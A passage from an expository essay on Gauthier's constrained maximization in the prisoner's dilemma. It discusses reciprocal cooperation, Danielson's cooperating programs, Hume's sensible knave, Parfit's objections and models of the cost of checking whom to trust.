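At the threshold, the help a player expects to forfeit by refusing equals the cost of giving it. Suppose every level of exposure between 0 and 1 is equally likely and the benefit is 6.25 times the cost. Then m = 0.2 and m = 0.8 are both solutions. People help innocent partners in 80 per cent of meetings at the first, but in only 20 per cent at the second. If the benefit is less than four times the cost, there is no solution with this distribution of exposure.

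People who cheat when they are unlikely to be seen are sometimes caught and labelled guilty, which gives others a reason to keep checking labels. Jiborn concludes that a community may do best with a strict norm that its members do not always follow. However, he assumes that labels are reliable and take no effort to check, and Gauthier had in mind one-off, unobserved dealings in which reputation is absent.

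### For and against exploiting the unconditional

Reciprocal cooperators would stop the drift without any help from defectors. An unconditional cooperator among them gets 0 from each meeting instead of 2/3, so the type cannot spread. Protecting the population in this way is also in their own interest, because where some unconditional cooperators remain, reciprocal cooperators earn more than constrained maximizers by a third of the unconditional cooperators' share of the population.

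Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, takes up a related conjecture by Rajiv Sethi and E. Somanathan. They had found that many kinds of reciprocal strategy can survive evolutionary pressure, but suspected that fewer would survive competition with one another. The table gives a small example. Constrained maximizers and reciprocal cooperators do equally well against exploiters, but the presence of a few unconditional cooperators can make one do better than the other.

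The argument against exploiting unconditional cooperators is that they have cheated nobody, and any harm they do comes through third parties who take advantage of them. Exploiting one also reduces the pair's total payoff from 4/3 to 1. Gauthier wants to show that rational people would accept moral constraints, so it would be awkward for him if the most successful constraint allowed people to exploit harmless people. Danielson evidently saw the difficulty, because he titled the chapter after the one on reciprocal cooperation "A moral monster?".

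The policy is also stronger than it needs to be to defend the population. When recognition is perfect, exploiters do better than constrained maximizers only if unconditional cooperators outnumber the constrained maximizers. A few unconditional cooperators among many conditional ones therefore do no damage, and a reciprocal cooperator who exploits them in such a population benefits at their expense without protecting anyone.

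Translucency adds a practical difficulty because Rose must now judge what Bill would do if she defected, and she cannot tell this from his record of cooperating with cooperators. If he is an unconditional cooperator, she gains 1/3 by defecting. If he is a conditional cooperator who can read her, he defects too and she loses 1/3. She should therefore defect only if she is more than 50 per cent sure that he would still cooperate.

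Onlookers may also mistake her for an exploiter, depending on the local norm. Under the rule Jiborn adopts, a player who refuses to help an innocent person becomes guilty, so she loses her good name if she exploits unconditional cooperators. He mentions an alternative rule under which people also become guilty by helping the guilty. He calls it "harsh on the meek", because others may then refuse to help unconditional cooperators. The self-interested case for reciprocal cooperation is therefore good where unconditional cooperators are common and easy to identify and nobody objects to how they are treated, but it does not answer the moral objection.

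### When each waits for the other

In the table, two constrained maximizers who meet are assumed to cooperate, but their rule does not guarantee this. Suppose Rose will cooperate if and only if Bill does, and Bill has the same rule about Rose. Both follow their rules if they both cooperate, but also if they both defect. Other pairs of rules have different problems.

| Rose's rule | Bill's rule | Outcomes that fit both rules |
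|---|---|---|
| Do the same as Bill | Do the same as Rose | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Do the same as Bill | Do the opposite of Rose | None |
| Do the opposite of Bill | Do the opposite of Rose | Rose alone cooperates, or Bill alone does |

Recognising the other person's rule more accurately does not help with the first row. Rose and Bill can each know the other's rule, know that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, and still not know whether to expect cooperation or defection. Whichever outcome they both expect will occur. Gauthier's p, their chance of cooperating, could therefore be 0 even between perfectly transparent people.

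Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such strategies systematically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He avoided circularity by arranging them in levels. The lowest level is the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. At the second level, Bill chooses a policy for responding to Rose's move: always cooperate, always defect, copy her, or do the opposite. At the third level, Rose chooses a move in response to each of Bill's four policies. Each policy refers only to something on a lower level, so every pair of policies gives exactly one outcome.

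Mutual cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at the third level. Rose cooperates if Bill copies her and defects against his other three policies. Bill then faces these payoffs:

| Bill's policy | Rose's move | Bill's resulting move | Bill's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Rose | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2/3 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1/3 |
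| Do the opposite | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |

Copying is Bill's best policy, and cooperating is Rose's best response to it, because if she defected, he would too, and she would get 1/3. Her policy is Danielson's reciprocal cooperation. If she instead followed constrained maximization, she would also cooperate with a Bill who always cooperates. Their mutual cooperation would still be an equilibrium, but Bill would get 2/3 whether he copied her or cooperated unconditionally, so nothing would keep him from becoming an unconditional cooperator, which is the two-person counterpart of the drift in the population.

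Howard's solution needs Rose and Bill to occupy different levels, and the theory does not specify who should take which. A policy in this game is an intention that the other player can see. According to the encyclopedia, it is also unclear why anyone should expect a player to carry out that intention when the player would do better by ignoring it.

Holly Smith (1991), in *Deriving Morality from Rationality*, raises that doubt against Gauthier, objecting that constrained maximization gives a rational agent too weak a reason to carry out her intention to cooperate. This is a serious problem when combined with the circle. Rose intends to cooperate if Bill will, so she has to predict what he will do. If she can't see why he would act on his own intention, she should predict that he will defect, and her rule then requires her to defect too. Bill reasons about her in the same way, so they both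 keep their caps even though they have the disposition Gauthier recommends.

MacIntosh argues that a disposition to cooperate is vulnerable once it has brought its benefit. After Alice has lent Bob the money, Bob no longer needs his honesty to get the loan, and he would gain by dropping it. One way to prevent this is to make the disposition a permanent mechanism, such as a very strong habit, but then Bob repays because he must, and MacIntosh doubts that this counts as rational, voluntary action. He prefers to treat the disposition as a change in what a person wants. Someone who has come to want to cooperate with people of the same inclination has no reason to stop wanting it after the other person has committed himself.

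He adds that the new preference must depend on what the other person prefers, not on what the other person does. Depending on what the other does would be "a vicious dependence", with each waiting for the other's decision. The cap payoffs support this. Suppose Rose now values cooperating with a similarly inclined partner at an extra 0.4, whatever that partner does. If Bill cooperates, she gets about 1.07 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0.4 by cooperating and 0.33 by defecting. Cooperating is better either way, so she needn't predict his choice. If she got the extra 0.4 only when he cooperated too, defecting would again be the better response to defection, and both outcomes would be possible, as before.

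This removes the circularity for people who can acquire such a preference and detect it in others. MacIntosh accepts that some people may be unable to acquire it. His wording also leaves it unclear whether the preference covers unconditional cooperators. In one place he describes it as a preference for cooperating with those who favour cooperation, which would include them. Elsewhere it is a preference for cooperating with those who have a similar preference, which would exclude them, because they do not care what their partners prefer.

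### Programs that can meet their own copies

Danielson approached the question as a designer. His agents are computer programs, which can contain lines that allow others to read and run them. This removes the worry about abandoned intentions, since a fixed program cannot later reverse a decision to cooperate. The circularity remains, however, because a program that chooses its move by running its partner may never stop. If the partner is a copy, it runs the first program, which runs the copy again, and so on, so neither ever makes a move.

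Danielson avoided this problem by giving up the literal rule. He wrote programs that approximate constrained maximization and reciprocal cooperation. They treat most partners as the rule would, and they do reach a decision when they meet copies of themselves, which is to cooperate.

A toy example, much cruder than Danielson's programs, shows how an approximation can end the loop. Suppose a program cooperates if its partner would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. When it meets a copy of itself, it checks how the copy would treat an unconditional cooperator. The copy would cooperate, because unconditional cooperators cooperate with each other, so the check ends and the program cooperates. An exploiter fails this test, but so does a reciprocal cooperator, because it would exploit an unconditional cooperator. Danielson's two programs do cooperate with each other, so they must use a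 subtler method. Proof and limited simulation are more general ways to end the loop.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Danielson's version of constrained maximization cooperates with itself and with unconditional cooperators, and defects against unconditional defectors. Whenever it moves at all, it seems sure to get at least the payoff from mutual defection. His reciprocal cooperator does equally well against itself, constrained maximizers and defectors, and gets 1 instead of 2/3 from unconditional cooperators. The simpler designs all have an obvious failing: defectors get only 1/3 from their own copies, unconditional cooperators get 0 from any program that recognises and exploits them, and programs that copy their partner lock up when they meet one that does the opposite of its partner.

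Even the better programs cannot reach a decision with every possible partner. The standard of success is also loose, because a program's score depends on which others take part. In Howard's games, a policy can be compared with every alternative on its level, but there is no complete list of programs to compare Danielson's with. The reciprocal cooperator outscores the constrained maximizer only because the comparison includes unconditional cooperators, and the two would tie without them.

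## Why not fake a cooperative disposition?

Danielson's programs can let a partner run them to see how they would behave. People have to judge one another by looks, talk and past conduct, all of which an exploiter can try to imitate. If he succeeds, he earns 1 under the cap payoffs, while two honest partners earn 2/3 each.

Faking is a serious problem for Gauthier because, on his account, honesty benefits a person only through what other people believe. Partners cooperate with Rose because they take her to be a constrained maximizer, and they would cooperate even if they were wrong. A selfish person therefore has a reason to seem trustworthy, but he has a reason to be trustworthy only if there is no easier way to seem so.

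### Hume's sensible knave

The objection is much older than Gauthier's theory. In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a "sensible knave" who accepts that society could not survive without respect for property, but sees that one more dishonest act will do society no great harm and may add a good deal to his fortune. He therefore follows the general rule that honesty is the best policy, but "takes advantage of all the exceptions."

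Hume admits that he would find it hard to convince such a person. He replies that decent people feel an aversion to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation tend to meet a temptation they cannot resist and then lose their reputation altogether. He adds that even a knave who is never caught has given up a clear conscience for "worthless toys and gewgaws." *Hume's Ethics*, a 2023 discussion of the passage, calls it debatable whether this answer is satisfactory. According to *A 'Sensible Knave'?* (2012), Hume reluctantly concedes that injustice can be a rational strategy for intelligent, selfish people who feel no aversion to it.

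Conscience can keep people honest. With the cap payoffs, betraying a cooperator brings an extra 1/3, so it does not tempt anyone whose guilt would outweigh that gain. Bob would need to feel more than $80,000 worth of guilt about keeping Alice's loan. But someone with feelings this strong is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma, and Gauthier does not want to assume such feelings because he wants to persuade people who have none. In a passage from *Morals by Agreement* that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier expects upbringing to teach people guilt but says that his argument does not appeal to it.

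### Gauthier's reply

Geoffrey Sayre-McCord examined how deception bears on moral reasons in his 1989 article "Deception and Reasons to be Moral". Derek Parfit states the objection to Gauthier directly in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, completed in 1994. He argues that self-interested people may do better by becoming trustworthy, but would do better still by only appearing trustworthy. Others would admit them to the same agreements, and they could break their promises whenever that benefited them.

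In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier argues that people are too translucent to fake a cooperative disposition reliably. An exploiter will sometimes fail to hide his intentions while negotiating an agreement, and will then lose the agreement. Gauthier's argument holds as long as the agreements that liars lose are worth more than the profits from their successful lies.

According to Parfit, Gauthier's later contribution to the collection *Reading Parfit* gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others. Gauthier argued instead that being able to promise sincerely brings benefits that outweigh the losses from keeping promises one could have broken safely. Parfit asks what those benefits could be if an insincere promise would have secured the same agreement. Peace of mind is one, but this is Hume's answer again, and Parfit thinks it too weak for Gauthier's purposes. Gauthier also pointed out that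 a generally trustworthy person could still make an occasional insincere promise. Parfit replies that this reduces the losses from being trustworthy but does not show any gain from it. He concludes that Gauthier still needs his earlier claim about translucency.

### Four ways of feigning

Translucency protects Alice only if Bob has something to hide while she is judging him. How much he has to hide depends on how he deceives her.

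The simplest method is a false assurance. Bob says that he will split the profit, while intending to keep her money. He then has a definite intention to conceal just when she is looking for it, so Gauthier's reply works best here. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) gives an example adapted from Hume's story of the two farmers. The farmer whose crops ripen first is about to sell up and retire to Florida, so he has no future dealings or reputation to protect. Gauthier supposes that this farmer is a poor deceiver and that his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will get him help. In a footnote, Gauthier concedes that insincere assurances sometimes work, and limits the essay to situations in which sincerity serves a person better, which he takes to be common enough to deserve attention.

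Bob may instead imitate an honest person's manner. He pays small debts promptly, speaks frankly about his finances and never promises Alice anything. She has no particular lie to detect and must rely on a general link between an honest manner and an honest character. Gauthier's reply works only if dishonest people find some part of that manner difficult or expensive to copy.

A third possibility is that Bob sincerely adopts a cooperative disposition and drops it after Alice has lent him the money. Parfit thinks someone who breaks an agreement could well have seemed trustworthy earlier, when he sincerely meant to keep it. Gauthier's reply applies if Bob plans the change in advance. He argues that a person can give a sincere assurance and later fail to honour it, but cannot choose to do both together, because giving a sincere assurance involves intending to honour it. If Bob plans from the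 start to drop his cooperative disposition, he already intends to cheat, and Alice may notice.

Gauthier's reply fails if Bob has no such plan and reconsiders only once he has the money. Alice read his intention correctly, and it then changed. Beforehand, she could at most have noticed that he tends to abandon resolutions when keeping them is against his interests. This tendency is a disposition, so it might show, but Bob may not know that he has it. If Bob acquired a preference for cooperating, as MacIntosh proposes, he would have no motive to reconsider. Alice would then have to distinguish a lasting preference from a resolution that will last only until he gets the loan.

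Finally, Bob can, like Hume's knave, keep most of his agreements and break a chosen few. Much of his honest appearance is then genuine. In another passage that MacIntosh quotes, Gauthier replies that only a truly honest person can expect the full benefits of honesty, because only such a person can rationally be admitted to agreements that depend on it. He adds that her disposition prevents her from taking advantage of the exceptions. This may be true of her, but it does not show that others will turn away someone nearly as honest. They will do so only if they notice the difference and care about it.

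### What a disguise is worth

Gauthier's model can show how much a disguise changes. The calculations that follow are illustrations with assumed numbers, and do not come from Gauthier or his critics. Suppose that constrained maximizers are half the population (r = 0.5) and cooperate in 70 per cent of their meetings with one another (p = 0.7). With the cap payoffs, average earnings per meeting are:

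| Chance that an exploiter deceives a constrained maximizer (q) | Constrained maximizer | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.433 | 0.367 |
| 0.4 | 0.383 | 0.467 |

Constrained maximizers recognise one another equally well in both rows. But exploiters pass for cooperators four times as often in the second row, so the type that earns less in the first row earns more in the second. The two types earn the same when q is about 0.23.

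These figures don't include the cost of the disguise. The disguise raises an exploiter's earnings by 0.1 per meeting, so someone who would be an exploiter anyway gains from it if it costs less than that. To do better than a constrained maximizer, he needs it to cost less than about 0.083.

The first exploiter to improve his disguise has a smaller margin. While the others remain easy to spot, constrained maximizers still earn about 0.433, and he does better than them only if the disguise uses up less than 0.033 of his payoff. As other exploiters copy him, they cheat constrained maximizers more often, so constrained maximizers earn less. A disguise that was not worthwhile for the first exploiter can therefore become worthwhile for later ones, unless cooperators become more careful in the meantime.

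### The selective deceiver

Hume's knave needs a different calculation because he does not betray everyone. Suppose he judges his partners just as a constrained maximizer does, but betrays a share s of the cooperators who trust him. His occasional dishonesty shows a little, so a constrained maximizer recognises him as a cooperator with chance p' instead of p. In each meeting with a constrained maximizer, he expects to gain p's(1 − u'') from betrayal, and to lose (p − p')(u'' − u') because fewer partners trust him. He does better than a constrained maximizer when

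p's(1 − u'') > (p − p')(u'' − u').

With the cap payoffs, both brackets containing u'' equal 1/3, so the condition becomes p' > p/(1 + s). If p is 0.7 and he betrays one trusting partner in ten, he gains unless p' falls below about 0.64. Over 100 meetings with constrained maximizers, he still gains if he loses six of the 70 partners who would have trusted an honest person, but not if he loses seven.

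The table gives the value of p' below which selective betrayal stops paying, when p is 0.7.

| Share of trusting partners betrayed (s) | Cap payoffs: u'' = 2/3, u' = 1/3 | Large gain from cooperating: u'' = 0.9, u' = 0.1 | Small gain from cooperating: u'' = 0.6, u' = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.699 | 0.673 |
| 0.1 | 0.636 | 0.691 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 0.467 | 0.659 | 0.233 |

Gauthier's argument is strongest in the middle column. When cooperation is very valuable, losing even one partner in seventy outweighs what the knave gains by betraying one in ten. But he can lose many partners and still gain overall if cooperation is worth little more than mutual defection.

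The share of constrained maximizers appears in Gauthier's inequality but not in this condition. The selective deceiver is as good as a constrained maximizer at avoiding exploiters, so a more honest population only gives him more opportunities.

Even so, the knave gains little by cheating. If nobody can tell him from an honest person, and q is 0.1, he averages 0.445 per meeting, compared with her 0.433. The effort of deciding whom to cheat could easily outweigh this gain. However, a sensible knave would cheat in the most valuable meetings rather than at random. Suppose that one meeting in ten is worth ten times as much as the others, and that he cheats only in those. Cheating then benefits him unless p' falls below about 0.46.

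### Do small faults of character show?

To answer the knave, Gauthier therefore needs people to be able to detect small faults of character, not just habitual cheating. With the cap payoffs, a man who betrays one trusting partner in ten will do better than an honest person unless he loses at least one in eleven of the partners an honest person would have had.

Gauthier gives little reason to expect this much. Liars may give themselves away, but the knave is lying only when he intends to cheat. If his partners can detect only his present intentions, he will lose some of the deals in which he planned to cheat and none of the others. With the cap payoffs, he then does better by planning to cheat as long as they detect his intention less than half the time. Bob would gain 100 by keeping the loan and 20 by honouring the deal, so Alice would have to detect his intention more than 80 per cent of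 the time to deter him.

Even partners who notice a small fault may have no reason to act on it. If Rose knows that Bill keeps his word nine times in ten, but cannot tell which occasion this is, she expects 0.6 from cooperating, compared with 1/3 from mutual defection. By Gauthier's definition, a constrained maximizer would cooperate with him. Alice would still lend to a borrower who honours nine loans in ten, because she expects to gain $8,000. She would refuse only if he cheated more than one lender in six, or if a more honest borrower wanted the same money. Competition for partners could therefore deter small betrayals, but Gauthier's model does not include it, because its agents meet at random.

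Hume's remark about temptation may be a better defence. If people who allow themselves a few exceptions soon allow themselves many, then s does not stay small, and their partners have more to notice. But Hume offers this as an observation about human weakness, and it gives a self-controlled knave no reason to reform. Gauthier could also claim that broken promises are always discovered. Parfit replies that Gauthier would then be giving up what is new in his theory and returning to the ancient claim that honesty is always the best policy.

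People also differ in how well they deceive. In *Reading Parfit*, Gauthier calls a disposition rational if no other humanly possible disposition would make one's life go better. Parfit points out that some people surely can appear trustworthy while remaining self-interested. By Gauthier's standard, trustworthiness would therefore be irrational even for hopeless liars. If each person should instead choose among the dispositions possible for her, hopeless liars have a reason to be honest that gifted liars lack.

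According to MacIntosh, Gauthier recognises that a purely economic agent with the mythical ring of Gyges, which gave its owner the power to deceive others and escape all punishment, would have no rational ground for behaving fairly. In *A Defence Of Constrained Maximization*, Dean (1997) likewise allows that straightforward maximization could become the right policy if everyone became much less translucent.

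### Does a rational disposition make the act rational?

Suppose Bob is a poor liar and becoming honest was the best thing he could do for himself. He now has Alice's money, and her opinion of him no longer matters. Gauthier holds that it is still rational for Bob to honour the deal, because it was rational for him to become honest. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, calls this step the Inheritance Principle: if a fully rational person's dispositions to choose are rational, so are the choices that come from them. If the principle is false, it may be rational for Bob to become honest and then drop his honesty once he has the loan.

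Parfit argues against the Inheritance Principle with a story about two people on a desert island who can see each other's dispositions. One always carries out his threats, and hopes to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other protects his freedom by becoming someone who ignores all threats. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless the other gives him a coconut. It was rational for the other man to become someone who ignores threats, so the Inheritance Principle implies that it is rational for him to refuse to hand over the coconut, even though he will die.

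Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. He later held that a person should act on a disposition only while she still has reason to believe that acquiring it made her life go better. A threat-ignorer who is about to die usually has no such reason. But Parfit changes the story so that the disposition saved the man's life some years ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Acquiring it made his life go better, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still let himself be killed, even though he would soon be free if he handed over one coconut.

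Gauthier could avoid this by requiring that the disposition be beneficial at the time of acting. The islander could then give up the coconut, but Bob could keep the money. Honesty benefited Bob while he was negotiating the loan, but if he can now break his promise quickly and in secret, he would be better off without honesty, if only for long enough to do so.

In another of Parfit's examples, Schelling's Case, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man rationally takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such acts are useful because they convince the robber that the man is insane. Parfit then supposes that the robber saw him take the drug and knows its effects, so burning the manuscripts achieves nothing. Because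 the act still comes from a disposition that was good for him to have, Gauthier's view still implies that it is rational, which Parfit finds very hard to believe.

Parfit can explain the value of honesty without the Inheritance Principle. A self-interested person should acquire whatever dispositions benefit him, including honesty if he is translucent enough. Bob gets the loan because he is honest when Alice looks at him. His later repayment is, from his point of view, an unwelcome side effect. In a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence, Gauthier had argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answers that the policy requires only the intention or disposition, and that a person can accept a policy while regretting some of its effects.

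Parfit also thinks that even if people may do better by believing that keeping promises is rational, this does not show that it is rational, because a useful belief can be false. Gauthier himself imagined a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and agreed that the reward would not make those beliefs true.

### Can Gauthier's position be repaired?

MacIntosh points out that Bob would gain by dropping his honesty once he has the loan. This counts against Gauthier even if acts inherit their rationality from dispositions, because the most profitable disposition for Bob at that point is an exploiter's, which makes keeping the money rational. Keeping it is also rational under Gauthier's own definition of rational choice as doing whatever best satisfies one's present preferences. MacIntosh's later article *Preference's Progress* (1991) develops the same objection.

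MacIntosh's own remedy, a preference for cooperating, makes repayment rational. But Bob is then doing what he most wants to do, so Gauthier has to give up the part of his theory that describes Bob as constraining the pursuit of his own preferences. MacIntosh accepts this consequence.

Dean defends Gauthier against the charge that Bob should change his policy after receiving the money. He argues that if a policy is best for a situation, it would be perverse to say it becomes wrong just because that situation arises. Bob knew when he promised that he would later have the money and be tempted to keep it, so he has learned nothing new. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Bob's original choice was a mistake, but it is less effective against Parfit, who agrees that the choice was right and says only that honesty has since stopped being useful to Bob.

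Dean also answers an objection that the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested to Parfit. Gauthier had first argued that the ordinary self-interest theory recommends replacing itself with his own theory. The objection is that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's conflicting theory must be false, and if it is false, its recommendation gives us no reason to accept his. Dean replies that the two theories conflict only in some kinds of choice. Gauthier distinguishes parametric from strategic choices with the example of Jane, who wants to go to a party only if Brian will not be there. Suppose Brian will stay away only if his father needs him to deliver pizza. Jane's decision then has no effect on his, so her choice is parametric. If Brian instead wants to go only if Jane does, each has to anticipate the other's decision, and the choice is strategic.

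Dean credits Sayre-McCord with observing that people need not be dealing with anyone when they choose a policy. That choice can therefore be parametric, and both theories prescribe the same parametric choices. The self-interest theory could be right about such choices and still recommend constrained maximization for dealings with other people. This answers the dilemma, but Dean acknowledges that Gauthier must still explain why a theory is mistaken if its followers do worse by its own standard.

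Darwall traces the disagreement between Parfit and Gauthier to their different starting points. Parfit starts with the aim that one's life should go well and uses it to judge acts and dispositions separately, so he sees nothing strange in a rational disposition that leads to irrational acts. Gauthier starts with an ideally rational person and asks what she would do. Darwall sees a tension in this, because Gauthier also relies on the value of maximizing one's own utility, which is closer to Parfit's approach.

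In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier puts more weight on whole courses of action. If the farmer who is retiring to Florida judges each act only by its consequences from then on, he knows in advance that he will have no sufficient reason to return his neighbour's help. He therefore cannot sincerely promise to return it, and he harvests alone. The best whole course of action he can choose is to give a sincere assurance and then honour it, and Gauthier takes this to be the farmer's reason for honouring it. Breaking a sincere assurance would be more profitable, but he cannot plan to do that.

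A critic might say that the farmer should deceive himself into believing that he will have a reason to help. Another might say that harvesting alone is the best a rational person can do. Gauthier answers the second by denying that rationality limits what a person can do in the way that a lack of strength or skill does. He finds it troubling that someone who acts successfully on her reasons should expect to do worse, by her own standard, than she could have done. He also rejects the assumption behind the self-deception proposal that reason always favours the act that best serves one's aim at the time. But he concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee success, because people see their choices differently at different times.

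The new argument gives a translucent person a reason to keep his word even if he could break it, but it gives a skilled deceiver no such reason. If the neighbour were a poor judge of sincerity, the farmer could adopt a single plan to give a false assurance, accept the help and leave for Florida, and he would do better by following it than by keeping his word.

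## What does it cost to find out whom to trust?

Judging a stranger's character takes time, and sometimes money. Gauthier's inequality has no term for either. Adding such a term to the cap example changes the result both when cooperators are rare and when they are common.

With free and perfect recognition, conditional cooperators earned r/3 more per meeting than exploiters, so they did better however few they were. Suppose Rose now has to give up 1/30 before each meeting to learn her partner's disposition. She gains 1/3 whenever her partner is a conditional cooperator, so she does better than an exploiter only if cooperators make up more than a tenth of the population. When cooperators are common, she could instead skip the check and cooperate with everybody. She would then lose 1/3 to each exploiter she met, so she does better than checking if fewer than one partner in ten is an exploiter.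 Other cooperators can do the same, and once enough of them stop checking, exploiters can take advantage of them again.

Some exploitation therefore survives, because without it nobody would have a reason to spend resources on checking partners. This result holds in several models, although they differ on whether the population ever stabilises.

### Frank's cooperators

In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, the economist Robert Frank (1987) uses the example of blushing to explain why a conscience might be worth having. A blush can reveal a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being known as someone who blushes helps in dealings that require trust. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, a review of Frank's later book, explains that guilt can similarly stop a person from cheating when a cool calculation favours it. Joseph Harrington published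 a comment on Frank's article, and Frank (1989) replied under the same title.

Frank's argument about scrutiny is easiest to follow with payoffs of 6 for exploiting a cooperator, 4 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. These are the cap payoffs multiplied by six. A cooperator can give up 1 to tell the types apart and then deal only with another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. Otherwise, she takes whichever partner comes along. When a share h of the population cooperates, she then gets 4 with probability h and 0 otherwise, an average of 4h. The two options are equally good when h is 3/4.

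Below that share, cooperators do better by looking. If h is 1/2, a cooperator gets 3 by looking and 2 by not looking. When cooperators look, exploiters can deal only with one another and get 2, so cooperators become more common. Above three-quarters, cooperators have no reason to look. If h is 0.9, a cooperator who doesn't look averages 3.6, but an exploiter who meets the same mix of partners averages 5.6, so exploiters become more common. The share of cooperators therefore moves back towards three-quarters from either side.

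At exactly three-quarters, exploiters would earn 2 if every cooperator looked and 5 if none did. If exploiters meet cooperators as often as anyone else does, they earn 3, the same as cooperators, when two-thirds of the cooperators look.

The share of exploiters in this model is the scrutiny cost divided by 4, so lowering the cost from 1 to 0.4 would reduce the share from a quarter to a tenth. In a short summary for students, *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, Frank describes the limiting case, in which every defector is born with a letter D on the forehead. Defectors could then deal only with each other and would die out. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* attributes to him the related argument that evolution will favour more investment in scrutiny when meeting a cheat is more harmful. It adds that investment in manipulation may grow with the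 gains from cheating.

The calculation assumes that a cooperator who pays 1 always finds a cooperative partner, however rare such partners are. If each payment of 1 let her check only one stranger, she would need ten checks on average where one person in ten cooperates, and would spend 10 to find a partnership worth 4. Even where three-quarters of people cooperate, she would need 4/3 checks on average and keep about 2.67, which is less than the 3 she would get without checking. The model therefore explains how exploiters survive among many cooperators better than it explains how a few cooperators could establish themselves among exploiters.

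### When the habit of checking evolves

In Frank's model, cooperators start or stop checking their partners as soon as doing so benefits them. Güth, Kliemt and Peleg (2000), in *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust*, instead treat checking as an inherited trait that spreads or dies out alongside honesty.

The model is a trust game in which the players are equally likely to be truster or trustee. The cap payoffs fit the model's assumptions. If the truster declines to trust, both get 1/3. If she trusts him and he honours that trust, both get 2/3, but if he abuses it, she gets 0 and he gets 1. Some players always give up C of their payoff to recognise honest trustees without error. The others give up nothing and know only the honest share of the population, so they trust everybody if that share is above a half and nobody if it is below.

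Checkers lose C in both roles but can use what they learn only as trusters, so they lose 2C for each useful check. If C is 1/60, this comes to 1/30, and checkers do better than non-checkers when between 10 and 90 per cent of the population is honest, the same limits as Rose's.

Honest players do better than exploiters only if enough people check. If fewer than half the players are honest, only checkers trust anyone, and they trust only honest people, so honest players do better as long as some checkers exist. If more than half are honest, non-checkers trust everyone. An honest trustee then gets 2/3 from every truster, while an exploiter gets 1 from a non-checker and 1/3 from a checker, so honest players do better only if more than half of the population checks.

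The two traits balance when half the players check and 90 per cent are honest. In general, the share of exploiters at this balance is 2C/n, where n is the payoff each player gets without trust. If n is 1/3, doubling C from 1/60 to 1/30 would double the share of exploiters from 10 to 20 per cent.

A population that starts away from this point never settles there. Suppose 95 per cent are honest and few people check. Exploiters do well and become more common. Once they exceed 10 per cent, checking becomes worthwhile and spreads, but exploiters keep increasing until half the population checks. Honesty then recovers, and when exploiters fall below 10 per cent again, checking starts to decline. In the main version of the model, the population keeps returning to its starting mix. Güth and colleagues show that this cycling does not depend on their simplest assumption about how fast each trait spreads.

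In an earlier model by Güth and Kliemt, players could choose whether to buy the information. A mixed population of honest people and exploiters could then be stable, and populations with a similar mix moved towards it. This makes sense because a buyer can respond at once to an increase in cheating, while an inherited habit of checking takes time to spread. A population without honest people was stable in the earlier model too, and for some costs and payoffs it was the only stable one.

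### Less reliable checks

Güth and colleagues also consider checks that are sometimes wrong. With the cap payoffs and the same cost, a check that identifies each type correctly 90 per cent of the time raises the exploiters' share at the balance point from 10 to 20 per cent. About 59 per cent of players must then check to keep honesty and exploitation equally profitable, compared with half when the check is perfect.

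The check must also be right more than two-thirds of the time, or honest trustees will not do better than exploiters. An honest trustee gains 1/3 when a checker trusts him and an exploiter gains 2/3, so honest trustees must pass the check more than twice as often as exploiters. Gauthier's model gives the same minimum accuracy for these payoffs once it allows for accidental exploitation.

Honesty can also die out because too few people check. When fewer than a tenth of the players are honest, checkers lose more than they gain by checking. If the checkers disappear, the remaining players trust nobody, and an honest trustee earns no more than an exploiter. If a truster then trusts somebody by mistake, an exploiter gains more from it than an honest trustee would.

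Güth and colleagues suggest that this could be prevented by a few "zealots", who insist on knowing their partners' true character even when checking costs them more than they gain from it. Zealots pick out honest trustees, and this advantage may raise the share of honest trustees to a level where ordinary people gain by checking.

### Paying too much for cooperation

A zealot pays more for information than it is worth in money. *Preferences and Cooperation* (Harris, 2018) finds that ordinary conditional cooperators may also overpay, and that overpaying can prevent them from becoming established.

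In Harris's prisoner's dilemma, players have some chance of learning a partner's type for free and can pay to raise it. Players he calls reciprocators prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. They pay only when their share of the population is neither very low nor very high. They do so to find one another when they are fairly rare, and to avoid exploiters when they are common. Rose had the same two reasons in the cap example.

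Reciprocators enjoy mutual cooperation for its own sake, since otherwise they would prefer to exploit. They therefore value a check that finds a cooperator more than it adds to their material payoff, but the material payoff determines which type spreads. Suppose Rose values mutual cooperation at 1 more than mutual defection, although it adds only 1/3 to her payoff. If each check takes 1/30 from her payoff, she is willing to start checking when one partner in thirty is a cooperator, but the checks don't make up for that loss until one in ten is. Between those two shares, checking lowers her payoff. Reducing the loss per check does not remove this range. If each check takes a tenth as much, she loses by checking when between one partner in 300 and one in 100 is a cooperator.

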